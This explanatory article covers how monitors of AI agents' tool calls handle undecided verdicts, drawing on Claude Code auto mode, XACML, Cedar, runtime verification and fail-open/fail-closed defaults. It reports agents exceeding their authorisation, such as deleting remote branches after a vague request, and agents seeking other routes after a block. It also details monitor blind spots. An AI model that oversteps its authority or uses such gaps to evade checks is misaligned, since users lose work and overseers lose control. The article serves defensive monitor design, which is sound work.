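# What an AI action monitor should do when it cannot decide

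## Action monitors and the reasons they fail to decide

An action monitor is a program or model that reviews an AI agent's proposed action before it runs and returns a verdict. The agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts by making tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a tool call as the name of a tool, such as "send e-mail", together with its arguments. The monitor's verdict is usually permit or deny, but it is undecided when the monitor can establish neither that the action is permitted nor that it is forbidden.

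Security engineers have had such checkpoints, called reference monitors, for ordinary software since the 1970s. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adopts a rule from Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles that every access must be checked. A conventional access rule specifies exactly who may do what, but an agent gets its authority mostly from a sentence somebody typed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, point out that such sentences are ambiguous and depend on context. Action monitors for agents are already in wide use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ships one called auto mode with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its subscription plans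 start in that mode from August 14, 2026.

### One action from request to execution

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a remote server that the whole team shares, or on both. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of their names, and issued a command to delete those branches. Suppose one of them is `billing-test`, which nobody has touched for four months.

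The delete command is a tool call. The enforcement point intercepts it before it reaches the shell, requests a verdict, and then lets the action run or stops it. In the system Shaw tested, the enforcement point is a software library around each tool, so every call needs a verdict before it runs. The decision point produces that verdict by evaluating the action against the policy. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the cycle in more detail. The monitor suspends the call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and tests that state against the policy. It then either commits the change or discards it and sends feedback to the agent.

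Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code checks actions. Claude Code first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then mostly go through without review, so the agent could list the branches. Nearly everything else, including the deletion, goes to a classifier, a second language model that works in two stages and either blocks or allows the action.

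Because the decision point and the enforcement point are separate components, the decision point can crash while the enforcement point is holding a suspended delete command. The enforcement point then has to do something with that command.

Anthropic's monitor would block the branch deletion. The stated grounds are that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The first and third are doubts about what the user meant, and the second concerns how much harm a mistake would do. None of them establishes that the user had ruled the deletion out. Claude Code can still treat the case as a deny because, under its policy, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Without that rule, the accurate verdict would be "undecided".

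### How the deletion can leave a monitor undecided

A monitor may be unable to decide whether an agent should delete the branch `billing-test` because it doesn't know who created it. Deleting the user's own branch is housekeeping, but deleting a colleague's branch destroys their work if it exists nowhere else. The project's history probably shows who created the branch, but the monitor may not have that history. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, because a hostile file or web page could plant text there to sway it. The agent therefore has the list of branches and the classifier does not. Anthropic accepts that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

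A lookup may not supply the missing fact either. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives each required piece of evidence a status at run time: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. A query for other people's commits on `billing-test` could return a name, return nothing, time out, or return last week's copy of the record. A time-out gives no information about ownership, and Song says that treating it as a verified negative is a common and damaging failure. Whether an empty result means "nobody else has worked here" depends on how complete the source is, and Song wants the people who specify the agent's behaviour to settle that in advance.

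Many facts are missing at any moment, but most do not affect the verdict. In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) offer a test for finding the ones that do: try every possible value for the missing fact, apply the policy to each, and see whether the verdict changes. If the policy forbids deleting any remote branch the user has not named, the owner of `billing-test` is irrelevant and the verdict is a firm deny. If the policy lets users delete only their own branches, the verdict depends on the owner and stays undecided. Shan and colleagues state that the true value must be among those tried, and that the test will not catch an invented value marked as known.

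Even if the monitor has the full history and knows that the user created every branch, the request is still vague. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two forms of this. In vague scope, the instruction names an outcome but leaves its extent or stopping point open. For example, "old" could mean a month or a year. In semantic ambiguity, a phrase has two readings that the agent could equally well carry out, only one of which the user meant. For example, "branches" could mean the local copies or the remote ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a similar request, "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe.

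An agent's login may well allow it to delete files, but that doesn't settle whether a monitor should let it. Zhang and colleagues insist that the ability to delete files is not permission to delete them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) frames the difficulty as two questions that designers tend to merge: whether an action would follow the rules, which a program can check exactly, and whether it would do what the user wanted, which a program can only estimate.

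Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents overstep without a monitor. They ran 286 tasks with four models in several configurations, and the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. Every task contained some pressure to overstep, so this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. The results do suggest that the boundary is hard to find even when there is no attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as a loosely worded request led to overstepping in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 17.6 percent for malicious instructions. Vagueness also affected the scoring. A human and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 runs, but one disagreement was over whether permission to send "performance dates" also covered the venue and the ticket tier.

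A policy may also not cover the action at all. For example, an organisation might have rules for code changes and production releases but none for deleting branches. In *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, the gate abstains from a firm verdict when none of its checks applies. A policy can close all such gaps with default deny, which forbids any action that no policy permits. Many policies are instead patched as gaps turn up. Since version 2.1.200, Claude Code's default block list has included a catch-all rule against deleting a resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which applies when no more specific deletion rule does.

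That catch-all can also conflict with another rule. Git, the version-control program, deletes a remote branch with its "push" command, and Anthropic allows pushes to any branch of the current project by default. Read literally, the permission and the catch-all both cover the deletion of `billing-test`. In Claude Code, the block list overrides the permission. If a policy doesn't rank its rules, the monitor is left with one rule that allows the deletion and one that forbids it. Two instructions from the same person can conflict in the same way, such as a standing setting that puts the remote server off limits and a request today to tidy it.

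When the monitor is a statistical model, it may also be uncertain. It might rate the deletion as only slightly more likely permitted than not. *FinVerify* abstains when a learned model reports a failure, and rejects only on the basis of a deterministic check. But a monitor can report uncertainty only if it detects it. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. For example, the user had asked for a clean-up without mentioning the destructive command the agent chose. The classifier let those actions through without returning an undecided verdict.

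The last cause is a problem in the system that runs the monitor. Shaw's decision point depends on a database, an in-memory store, a policy engine and a network, and it gives no verdict if a required one fails. It also gives none when one of its workers is already handling 64 requests, or when its two policy engines, which evaluate every rule separately as a cross-check, disagree. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the decision point recorded a decision but the client got no answer. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6 percent of the total, arrived after the client's two-second deadline. By then the enforcement point had stopped waiting, so the action was undecided to the enforcement point even though the decision point had reached a verdict. The measurements come from one laptop under artificial stress, so they illustrate the failures but don't establish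 how common they are.

In Claude Code, the monitor can fail to decide because a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request or because the software cannot parse the classifier's reply. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues for defining this category of failure narrowly. Its gate may report incapacity only when the request it receives is malformed or when a file the check depends on is missing or unreadable. If the agent submits empty work, the gate must reject it, because "there was nothing to check" is already a finding. By that standard, the monitor should deny a delete command with an empty list of branches, because the fault is in the agent's proposal.

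### What it would take to settle the matter

These causes call for different remedies, and they sort into three kinds accordingly.

More information resolves some doubts, including who owns `billing-test`. For example, another deletion rule in Claude Code blocks certain forced deletions when the target is a variable whose value the classifier has never received. The block clears once the agent writes out the actual path or the user names it. Anthropic now also gives the classifier the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and has added a check on whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

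Only someone with authority can settle other kinds of doubt. Searching the project's history won't reveal what the user meant by "old", fill a gap in the policy, or rank two rules that its owners left unranked. The user can say what "clean up" meant but may have no right to decide what happens to a colleague's branch. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with an insurance case in which a junior underwriter has the software access to approve an $8.2 million exposure but not the authority, so the underwriter's approval doesn't settle the matter.

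The third kind is failure of the monitor itself. If the decision point is down, there is no verdict even when the deletion is clear-cut, with a named branch, a known owner and a matching rule. Asking the user what "clean up" meant would not fix the outage.

Low confidence doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories because it is a symptom. The classifier may be unsure because it lacks the owner's name, because the request has two readings, or because the model is weak on unusual commands. The confidence score alone does not distinguish these causes. A time-out can also be hard to classify. If the project server fails to answer one ownership query, the decision point is still running and the problem is a missing fact, even though a breakdown caused it.

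Published schemes make similar distinctions but divide the cases somewhat differently. Song separates abstaining for lack of evidence, escalating a risky decision to an accountable human, and asking the caller to clarify an ambiguous request, arguing that combining them hides what went wrong. Bhadane and colleagues have separate outcomes for naming the missing facts, routing the case to a reviewer, and pausing the case, for instance when it is unclear which version of a policy applies. They leave infrastructure faults out of their classification, which is defensible in a theory of business decisions, but an enforcement point with a suspended command has to handle those faults too.

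### From verdict to response

A verdict describes what the monitor could establish about an action. The response is what the enforcement point then does. Many systems conflate the two by naming the third verdict after a response, as *Before the Tool Call* (2026) does with "escalate" and *Agentao* (2026) does with "prompt". Shaw's system shows that they can be separated. When the client receives no answer, a setting for each role determines whether it refuses the call or runs it and records that it ran without a decision. Another setting, for roles that are only being observed, lets an action run even when the decision point has recorded a deny, which would otherwise block it.

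Errors become visible at the response. A missed violation, or false negative, is a forbidden action that runs: `billing-test` held a colleague's only copy, and now it is gone. A false block, or false positive, is a permitted action that the monitor stops: the user did want the remote branches deleted, and they are still there. Anthropic reported both rates for an early version of its classifier. It stopped 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, a single action moves the second figure by about two percentage points. An undecided verdict is not yet an error of either sort. It can turn into one, depending on what the enforcement point does with the suspended command, and there are four things it can do:

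- **Run:** let the deletion go ahead, with or without a record that no firm verdict stood behind it.
- **Block:** stop the deletion and return a refusal to the agent, which may then look for another way to do the task.
- **Check again:** keep the command on hold while software retries the decision point, looks up the owner of the branch, or passes the case to a different model.
- **Ask:** keep the command on hold and put the question to the user, the branch's owner or whoever else has the authority to answer it.

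## How an undecided result is recorded and combined with others

A policy usually contains many rules, and the decision point may fail to evaluate just one of them. Whether that failure leaves the whole verdict undecided depends on what decision the rule could have returned. Long before AI agents existed, security engineers worked out an answer in XACML, a standard language for writing access rules and combining their results. The approved text is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by the industry standards body OASIS. OASIS's September 2024 draft of version 4.0 merges some older constructs but keeps the same four possible decisions.

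### XACML's four decisions

A rule in XACML has an effect, which is either Permit or Deny, and usually a condition. The decision point tests the condition against the request. If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect, and if it is false, the rule returns NotApplicable. If the decision point cannot work out whether the condition is true, the rule returns Indeterminate. The policy then returns one of these four values to the enforcement point.

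Suppose an organisation has two rules about deleting branches. A Permit rule lets project members delete any branch that nobody has touched for ninety days. A Deny rule forbids deleting a branch that a colleague created. An agent working for a project member proposes to delete `billing-test`, which has been idle for four months. The ninety-day rule returns Permit. The rule about colleagues' branches needs the creator's name and can return Indeterminate without it.

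An evaluation that reaches neither Permit nor Deny returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that the evaluation worked but no rule covered the request, so the policy has a gap. Indeterminate means that the evaluation hit an error, such as a missing fact, invalid syntax in the policy, or a division by zero. Conflicts between rules usually produce neither value, because the policy's author picks a combining algorithm, which turns the separate results into one and sets which of Permit and Deny takes precedence. *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes an exception, the older "only-one-applicable" algorithm, which returned Indeterminate when two policies covered the same request. The version 4.0 draft removes that algorithm.

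XACML calls a fact about the user, resource, action or environment an attribute, and a setting called MustBePresent controls what happens when one is missing. If the setting is true, the result is Indeterminate. If it is false, which is the default, the decision point substitutes an empty list and continues the evaluation. This can stop a prohibition from applying. For example, the test "is any listed creator someone other than the user?" is false for an empty list, so the rule about colleagues' branches returns NotApplicable and the ninety-day rule alone determines the verdict. The agent then deletes `billing-test`, and the verdict does not show that a fact was missing.

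Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, report a similar bug in their own software for checking agents. One component supplied facts in a nested format and another in a flat one. A rule about personal data therefore worked during enforcement but silently evaluated to false when the software measured compliance, and the same rules produced two different compliance rates.

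When the decision point returns Indeterminate, it can attach a code showing whether the cause was a missing attribute, a syntax error or a processing error. If an attribute is missing, it can also list the attributes it needs, though it may withhold the list for security reasons. The enforcement point can then look up those attributes and resubmit the request. Under the draft, the decision point must not list any attribute that the request already supplied, so the exchange has to end eventually in Permit, Deny or Indeterminate for some other reason. For the branch deletion, the useful answer is "Indeterminate, creator of the branch missing", because a lookup might supply the creator.

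### What the failed rule could have returned

A plain Indeterminate does not show whether the failed rule was a permission or a prohibition. OASIS therefore defines three extended values for use while the decision point is combining results:

- **Indeterminate{P}:** the result could have been Permit, but not Deny.
- **Indeterminate{D}:** the result could have been Deny, but not Permit.
- **Indeterminate{DP}:** the result could have been either.

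A Permit rule that fails to evaluate returns Indeterminate{P}, since it would otherwise have returned Permit or NotApplicable. A Deny rule that fails to evaluate returns Indeterminate{D}. Indeterminate{DP} arises in policies that contain both kinds of rule.

Li and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such values using two possible worlds, one in which the failed rule applies to the request and one in which it does not. If the combined result is the same in both worlds, the decision point can return that result despite the failure. Shan and colleagues' test for missing facts uses the same idea.

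Deny-overrides is the combining algorithm for policies in which a prohibition should take priority over a permission. If any rule returns Deny, the combined result is Deny, whatever the other rules return. The extended values affect the result only when no rule returns Deny.

Deny-overrides returns Permit when it combines Permit with Indeterminate{P}. For example, the ninety-day rule returns Permit, and another rule, which lets administrators delete any branch, returns Indeterminate{P} because the directory of administrators is offline. If the user is an administrator, both rules permit the deletion. If not, the ninety-day rule still does, so the verdict is Permit either way.

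Deny-overrides returns Indeterminate{DP} when it combines Permit with Indeterminate{D}. For example, the ninety-day rule again returns Permit, but the rule about colleagues' branches returns Indeterminate{D} because the creator of `billing-test` is unknown. The verdict should be Deny if a colleague created the branch and Permit if the user did.

If no rule permits the deletion and a rule prohibiting it cannot be evaluated, the result is Indeterminate{D}, which means the true answer is either Deny or NotApplicable. In a system with default deny, both forbid the action, so a firm deny would be justified. But OASIS does not let the decision point return extended values such as Indeterminate{D}. The enforcement point receives only a plain Indeterminate and cannot distinguish this case from one in which the action might have been permitted.

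Version 2.0 of XACML had no extended values, and its deny-overrides algorithm for combining whole policies treated every Indeterminate as a Deny. Li and colleagues give an example with two policies. The first contains a prohibition that does not apply and a permission that fails to evaluate, so its result is Indeterminate. The second permits the request. The algorithm converts the Indeterminate to Deny, so the system refuses a request that no rule forbids.

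In *XACML 3.0 wd 7*, a reply on the public comment list, committee member Erik explained that the standard's committee knew about the problem, which it called "bias", but did not want to change the meaning of algorithms it had already defined. It added new ones under new names instead. Erik also argued that a general combining algorithm should not decide that denial is the safe outcome. On this view, the enforcement point should make that choice, or a policy author should make it by deliberately picking an algorithm that eliminates Indeterminate.

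Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a vendor's documentation, describes a version of deny-overrides without the refinement, in which any Indeterminate takes precedence over Permit. Under that version, the deletion would be undecided because the directory of administrators is offline, even though the ninety-day rule clearly permits it.

Even the extended values lose some information, because they describe each rule separately. Suppose a policy has only two rules: users may delete branches they created, and users may delete a colleague's branch once it has been idle for ninety days. The creator of `billing-test` is unknown, so both rules return Indeterminate{P}, and deny-overrides combines them into Indeterminate{P}. Yet the deletion is permitted whoever created the branch, because one of the rules must apply. The two recorded results are not enough to show this, but a decision point could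 find it out by running the whole policy once for each possible creator, as Shan and colleagues propose.

### Methods that always return a firm verdict

OASIS provides two algorithms for policy authors who want a firm verdict every time. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule returns Permit, and Deny in every other case. If the only permission fails to evaluate, the verdict is Deny, but a prohibition that fails to evaluate has no effect. For example, if the ninety-day rule returns Permit and the rule about colleagues' branches returns Indeterminate{D}, the verdict is Permit, and the agent may delete a colleague's work. The verdict would be the same if the prohibition had evaluated correctly to Deny, because the algorithm stops at the first Permit. The other algorithm, permit-unless-deny, returns Permit unless some rule returns Deny, so a failed prohibition can lead to Permit even if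 no rule permits the action.

Deny-unless-permit is safer as an outer layer. If an inner policy combines the two branch rules with deny-overrides, its result for `billing-test` is Indeterminate{DP}, and an outer policy using deny-unless-permit turns that into Deny. OASIS recommends deny-unless-permit mainly for the top level of a policy structure. However, a Permit from any other policy at the outer level would still let the deletion through.

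Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, has no undecided verdict. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes its use in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running AI agents, where the result is always allow or deny. According to Cedar's security guide, requests are denied by default, a single "forbid" policy that evaluates to true overrides every permission, and the evaluator ignores any policy that raises an error. A comment in Cedar's source code says that the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist". The developers debated other ways of handling errors but implemented only skipping.

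If a "forbid" policy raises an error and a "permit" policy succeeds, the verdict is allow, as it is under deny-unless-permit. The two methods differ when the "forbid" policy also succeeds, as the table shows.

| Results of the rules | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permits, another permission fails | Permit | Permit | Allow |
| One permits, a prohibition fails | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Allow |
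| One permits, a prohibition applies | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| Only a permission, which fails | Indeterminate{P} | Deny | Deny |
| Only a prohibition, which fails | Indeterminate{D} | Deny | Deny |
| No rule applies | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny |

One reasonable argument for skipping errors is that, when many teams write policies for one application, a single faulty "forbid" policy cannot then block everyone's requests. The drawback is that an error can remove a prohibition when somebody needs it. Policy authors can reduce this risk by putting a test that might cause an error in the permission instead of the prohibition. Under the rule "permit the deletion if the branch is idle and the user created it", a missing creator makes the permission fail, and default deny then forbids the deletion. Policy authors can also catch some errors before any request arrives by validating policies against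 a schema, which describes the data the policies expect.

### Verdicts on an unfinished record

An access rule in XACML or Cedar usually concerns one request. Other rules concern the order of events over a whole task, such as "never delete a branch before the user has approved it". Runtime verification, the field that checks such rules against a running system, has its own third verdict.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, work with linear temporal logic, or LTL, a notation for statements about sequences of events that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Statements in LTL are about infinite sequences, whereas a monitor has only ever seen a finite record. Bauer and colleagues therefore define the verdict by considering every way in which the record could continue:

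- The verdict is true if every continuation satisfies the rule.
- The verdict is false if no continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

Once a verdict is true or false, no later event can change it. Under the rule "no deletion until approval", the verdict is inconclusive while the agent has only listed the branches, because either a deletion or an approval could still come first. If the agent then deletes a branch, the verdict becomes false. If the user approves first, it becomes true and stays true even if the agent deletes branches later. Bauer and colleagues show how to build a monitor that reports true or false at the earliest event that justifies it. They argue that a monitor with only two values would mislead, because it could not distinguish a rule that is permanently satisfied from one that the system may still break.

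For some rules, a monitor can only ever return inconclusive. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually answered". Whatever the record contains, the system might still answer every request, which would satisfy the rule, or it might leave the next request unanswered for ever, which would break it. A long delay does not prove that the rule is broken, because the answer could still arrive.

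A rule is monitorable if a monitor can be of some use in checking it, but researchers disagree on what that requires. Under the weakest definition, some finite record must settle the rule. Bauer and colleagues also require that, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation can still settle it. The rule "either the second event is an approval, or the agent never stops sending status reports" meets the weakest definition but not theirs. An approval as the second event settles the rule, but after any other second event only the part about status reports remains, and no finite record can settle that part. Researchers call a record an ugly prefix if no finite continuation of it can settle the rule. Amjad and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that ugly prefixes never arise for rules of the form "this bad thing never happens" or "this good thing eventually happens".

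A designer can often replace an unmonitorable rule with a stricter one. "The agent answers every request within ten steps" is monitorable because ten steps without an answer violate it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a supervisor that can require an immediate response. When an event creates an obligation, the supervisor prompts the agent to fulfil it and rejects the agent's next action if that action does not do so.

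RV-LTL, a four-valued logic, divides inconclusive into "presumably true" and "presumably false" according to what the verdict would be if the record ended now. For the rule that every request gets an answer, the verdict is presumably false while any request is unanswered and presumably true otherwise. Either verdict can change with the next event. The distinction helps track open obligations and judge a run that has just finished.

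Inconclusive verdicts are also hard to combine. Amjad and colleagues give two statements, each made of two parts joined by "or", and every part is inconclusive at the start of a run. In everyday terms, the first is "the agent will at some point delete something, or it will at some point do something other than delete", which is already certain to be true because the next event must be one or the other. The second is like "the agent will at some point delete something, or the user will at some point stay silent", which remains open if neither need ever happen. A fixed table for combining verdicts would give both statements the same verdict, so it would get at least one wrong. The two rules about the creator of `billing-test` had the same problem. Amjad and colleagues solve it by recording, for each part, the full set of event sequences that would make it true or false, and combining those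 sets instead of the verdicts. They suggest treating inconclusive as the absence of a truth value rather than a third one.

### Why an inconclusive verdict is usually no reason to block

An inconclusive verdict often means only that nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an agent spends forty steps reading files and running tests before it asks for permission to delete a branch. The verdict on the rule "no deletion until approval" is inconclusive at each of those steps, so a monitor that blocked on inconclusive verdicts would stop the agent from reading its first file. In XACML, by contrast, Indeterminate means that a check could not be completed, so a rule may already forbid the action.

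The monitors that Bauer and colleagues describe only detect violations and leave any response to other software. An action monitor has to decide something narrower, which is whether to permit the proposed action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states the condition formally. Let *u* be the sequence of effects that have already happened, *x* the effect of the proposed action, and *L* the set of sequences that do not break the rule. The monitor should permit the action exactly when *ux*, the old sequence with the new effect added, belongs to *L*. Under the rule "no deletion until approval", reading a file keeps the sequence inside *L*, while deleting a branch before approval takes it outside. The monitor can therefore give each action a firm permit or deny even while its verdict on the rule as a whole remains inconclusive.

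This works for rules whose violation can be shown by a finite record, if the monitor has the facts it needs. Ferrando's software translates the outputs of different monitors into a common set of verdicts that distinguishes "inconclusive" from "error". Whoever connects a monitor still has to decide how to translate each output. If a temporal monitor reports "inconclusive" only because the task is unfinished, treating that as an undecided action would cause needless blocks or questions.

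A blocked attempt can cause a similar problem. Suppose the monitor's rule is "the agent never requests an unapproved deletion". The agent requests one, and the enforcement point blocks it. The branch is safe, but the request still happened, so the verdict is permanently false, and a system that blocks on every violation will then refuse everything the agent proposes. Ferrando recommends that the monitor check the current request against the effects that actually occurred, while a separate audit log records the failed attempt. Resetting the monitor after each block instead would be unsafe because it could also erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal.

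### Monitors that see only part of the record

A monitor may also return a firm verdict without having the information to justify it. According to Ferrando, a monitor with a partial view can always be right if and only if histories that look identical to it call for the same answer. For instance, a monitor that can see that an approval happened, but not which branch it was for, can't tell an approval for `old-logo` from one for `billing-test`.

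Ferrando tested this with an agent workflow in which every report about a security incident needed approval for that same incident. The workflow ran across LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Six of the eight reporting requests in the test were unsafe. When the monitor received events from both systems, labelled by incident, all eight verdicts were correct. Without the labels, it let one unsafe report through because it accepted approval for a different incident. When it received only the MCP events, it had no record of the approvals and blocked both safe reports.

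In both faulty set-ups, the monitor gave firm but wrong answers instead of undecided verdicts that could have alerted people to the missing information. The test was small and used scripted action sequences, so it illustrates how these errors arise but doesn't measure how often they occur.

A less obvious problem is that filtering can hide how old an approval is. In another experiment, Ferrando let the agent repair a system only if it had an approval no more than six steps old, and the monitor counted steps by counting the events it received. If someone filtered out routine diagnostic events to save time, the monitor would count fewer steps and could treat an expired approval as current. Events can also get lost on the way to the monitor. When Ferrando's software detects such a gap, it marks the monitor as out of sync with the record, which gives the enforcement point a reason to distrust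 the verdict.

A second monitor with a different view can supply some of the facts the first one lacks. The same experiment used one monitor that tracked approvals and backups, and another that read the text and destination of outgoing reports. In 34 scripted decisions, six of them unsafe, each monitor on its own let two unsafe actions through. When a rejection from either monitor was enough to block an action, no unsafe actions got through and no safe ones were blocked. The pair did better because the monitors had different information, so running two copies of a monitor with the same view would not have helped.

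### Counting actions that nobody checked

Organisations also use monitors' records to calculate how often an agent follows its rules, but an action without a verdict cannot be counted as either following or breaking them. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a separate "unevaluated" state for actions whose check failed, for example because a rule was malformed or the policy store was unreachable. Their software leaves these actions out of both the compliant count and the total.

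Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. The monitor finds that 800 complied and 100 broke a rule, and it fails to check the other 100. Counting the unchecked actions as compliant gives a compliance rate of 90 percent, and counting them as violations gives 80 percent. Leaving them out gives 800 out of 900, or about 89 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the first two methods distort the result without a visible sign.

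Leaving out the unchecked actions can also mislead, because it assumes that they resemble the checked ones. They may differ if the monitor fails mostly on long or unusual commands. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a related problem in a comparison planned for 2,000 tasks, of which 1,365 produced no usable response, mostly because the model returned empty text. They warn that a model that returns nothing might well have broken its contract too, so the remaining 635 tasks may be unrepresentative. For the agent with 1,000 actions, reporting the number of unchecked actions and the full range from 80 to 90 percent is more informative than reporting 89 percent alone.

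How to count an undecided result also depends on what the statistic is for. Song counts an indeterminate grade as a failure when the rule concerns safety or abstention, but excludes it and reports it separately when the rule concerns quality. This division makes sense if a safety rating is meant to show what testers have established, since an unchecked action is no evidence of safety. It would be a poor way to estimate how often the agent misbehaves.

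*AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents after a run, further divides the unresolved cases. An assessment is unknown if the available facts establish neither success nor a violation. It is invalid if the record belongs to the wrong agent or set of rules. An interrupted run counts as a measurement failure. An investigator would need more evidence for an unknown assessment, the correct record for an invalid one, and a new run after an interruption.

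## Fail-open and fail-closed defaults when no decision arrives

Suppose an agent asks to delete `billing-test` and the decision point has crashed. The enforcement point is holding the command and will not get a verdict, not even "undecided". A fail-open system lets the deletion run, and a fail-closed system blocks it. Someone has to choose between them in advance, because the crashed decision point can't assess the action.

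### Default deny does not settle the question

A system can have default deny and still fail open, because default deny only covers cases where the decision point works and finds no rule that permits the action. Failing closed means blocking the action when the decision point gives no usable answer.

The confusion comes partly from the name of an older principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They advise basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion" because of the mistakes people make when writing rules. If somebody forgets to permit a legitimate action, the system refuses it and the person who needed it soon complains, but if somebody forgets to forbid a harmful action, the system allows it and ordinary use may never reveal the gap.

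This argument is about what the rules should cover and assumes that something is there to apply them. A system can follow the principle and still fail open. For example, its policy might contain no permission to delete a colleague's branch, so a working decision point would deny the deletion. But if the enforcement point runs any action it receives while the decision point is down, the branch is deleted anyway. Conversely, a monitor might allow everything except a short list of forbidden commands but fail closed, so a crash would stop the agent from reading a file that no rule protects.

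Part of the reasoning does apply to breakdowns. When a fail-closed monitor crashes, work stops and people notice, whereas a fail-open monitor can be down for weeks unnoticed unless it raises an alert. This advantage is smaller with agents, because an agent that receives a refusal may try another route instead of reporting it. Blocking also has a drawback in Saltzer and Schroeder's own terms, since they count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information.

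Failing closed also requires an enforcement point that can stop an action before it runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish denial before an action from denial after it, which lets the action run and withholds only the result. Some agent frameworks offer only denial after the action. A monitor attached to such a framework can hide the output of a command that deletes a branch, but it can't prevent the deletion.

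### How XACML assigns the choice

XACML, the access-control standard whose four decisions the previous section explained, defines three kinds of enforcement point. They differ mainly in what they do when the decision point returns neither Permit nor Deny. A decision can also come with an obligation, a duty such as notifying the branch's owner, which the enforcement point may be unable to carry out. The table gives the rules in OASIS's version 3.0.

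| Decision received | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Run | Run | Run |
| Deny | Block | Block | Block |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Block | Run |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | Block | Run |
| Permit, with an obligation it cannot carry out | Must not run | Block | Run |
| Deny, with an obligation it cannot carry out | Unclear | Block | Run |

A base enforcement point can therefore respond to an Indeterminate in any way and still comply with the standard, so two compliant products could treat the same failed check in opposite ways. OASIS left this behaviour undefined in its 2024 draft of version 4.0. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) describes the successor language, which keeps the same four decisions.

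In the last row of the table, a permit-biased enforcement point can delete the branch even though the decision point returned Deny. This happens if, for example, the policy attaches an obligation to notify the owner but the mail server is down. *Base and Permit-biased PEPs*, a message on OASIS's developer list for the standard, confirms this reading and adds that a permit-biased enforcement point also allows the request when it gets no answer.

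A single bias setting covers both gaps in the policy and failures of the monitor. An organisation that wants to deny actions its policy doesn't cover, but let work continue during an outage, can't do both with the bias alone. It could put the deny-unless-permit algorithm at the top level of its policy, so that a working decision point always returns Permit or Deny, and then use a permit-biased enforcement point. Apart from problems with obligations, the bias would then matter only when no answer arrived.

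OASIS allows an enforcement point with either bias to consult another decision point or resubmit the request before it falls back on that bias.

### Kubernetes and web browsers

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a setting for whether to fail open or closed. An organisation can register an admission webhook, an outside service that checks changes before Kubernetes accepts them. For example, the webhook might reject any program that asks for administrator rights. If the webhook returns an error or misses its deadline, which is ten seconds by default, Kubernetes rejects the change if the `failurePolicy` field is set to "Fail" and lets it continue if the field is set to "Ignore". The default is now "Fail", although an earlier beta version of the interface used "Ignore".

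Setting a webhook to "Fail" can create a deadlock. If the webhook runs on the cluster of machines it guards, its failure may block the change that would restart it. Operators commonly avoid this by exempting the parts of the cluster that the webhook needs. For webhooks that modify requests, the Kubernetes documentation recommends "Ignore" combined with a separate check of the final result. A webhook outage then doesn't block compliant changes, and the separate check can still catch changes that break a rule.

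Web browsers have usually failed open when they could not find out whether a website's certificate had been revoked. A certificate is a signed statement that a website is the one it claims to be, and the authority that issued it can revoke it, for instance after somebody steals the site's private key. For years, browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority's server while loading the page. If no reply came, most loaded the page anyway. Otherwise, an outage at one authority would have made every site that used its certificates unreachable.

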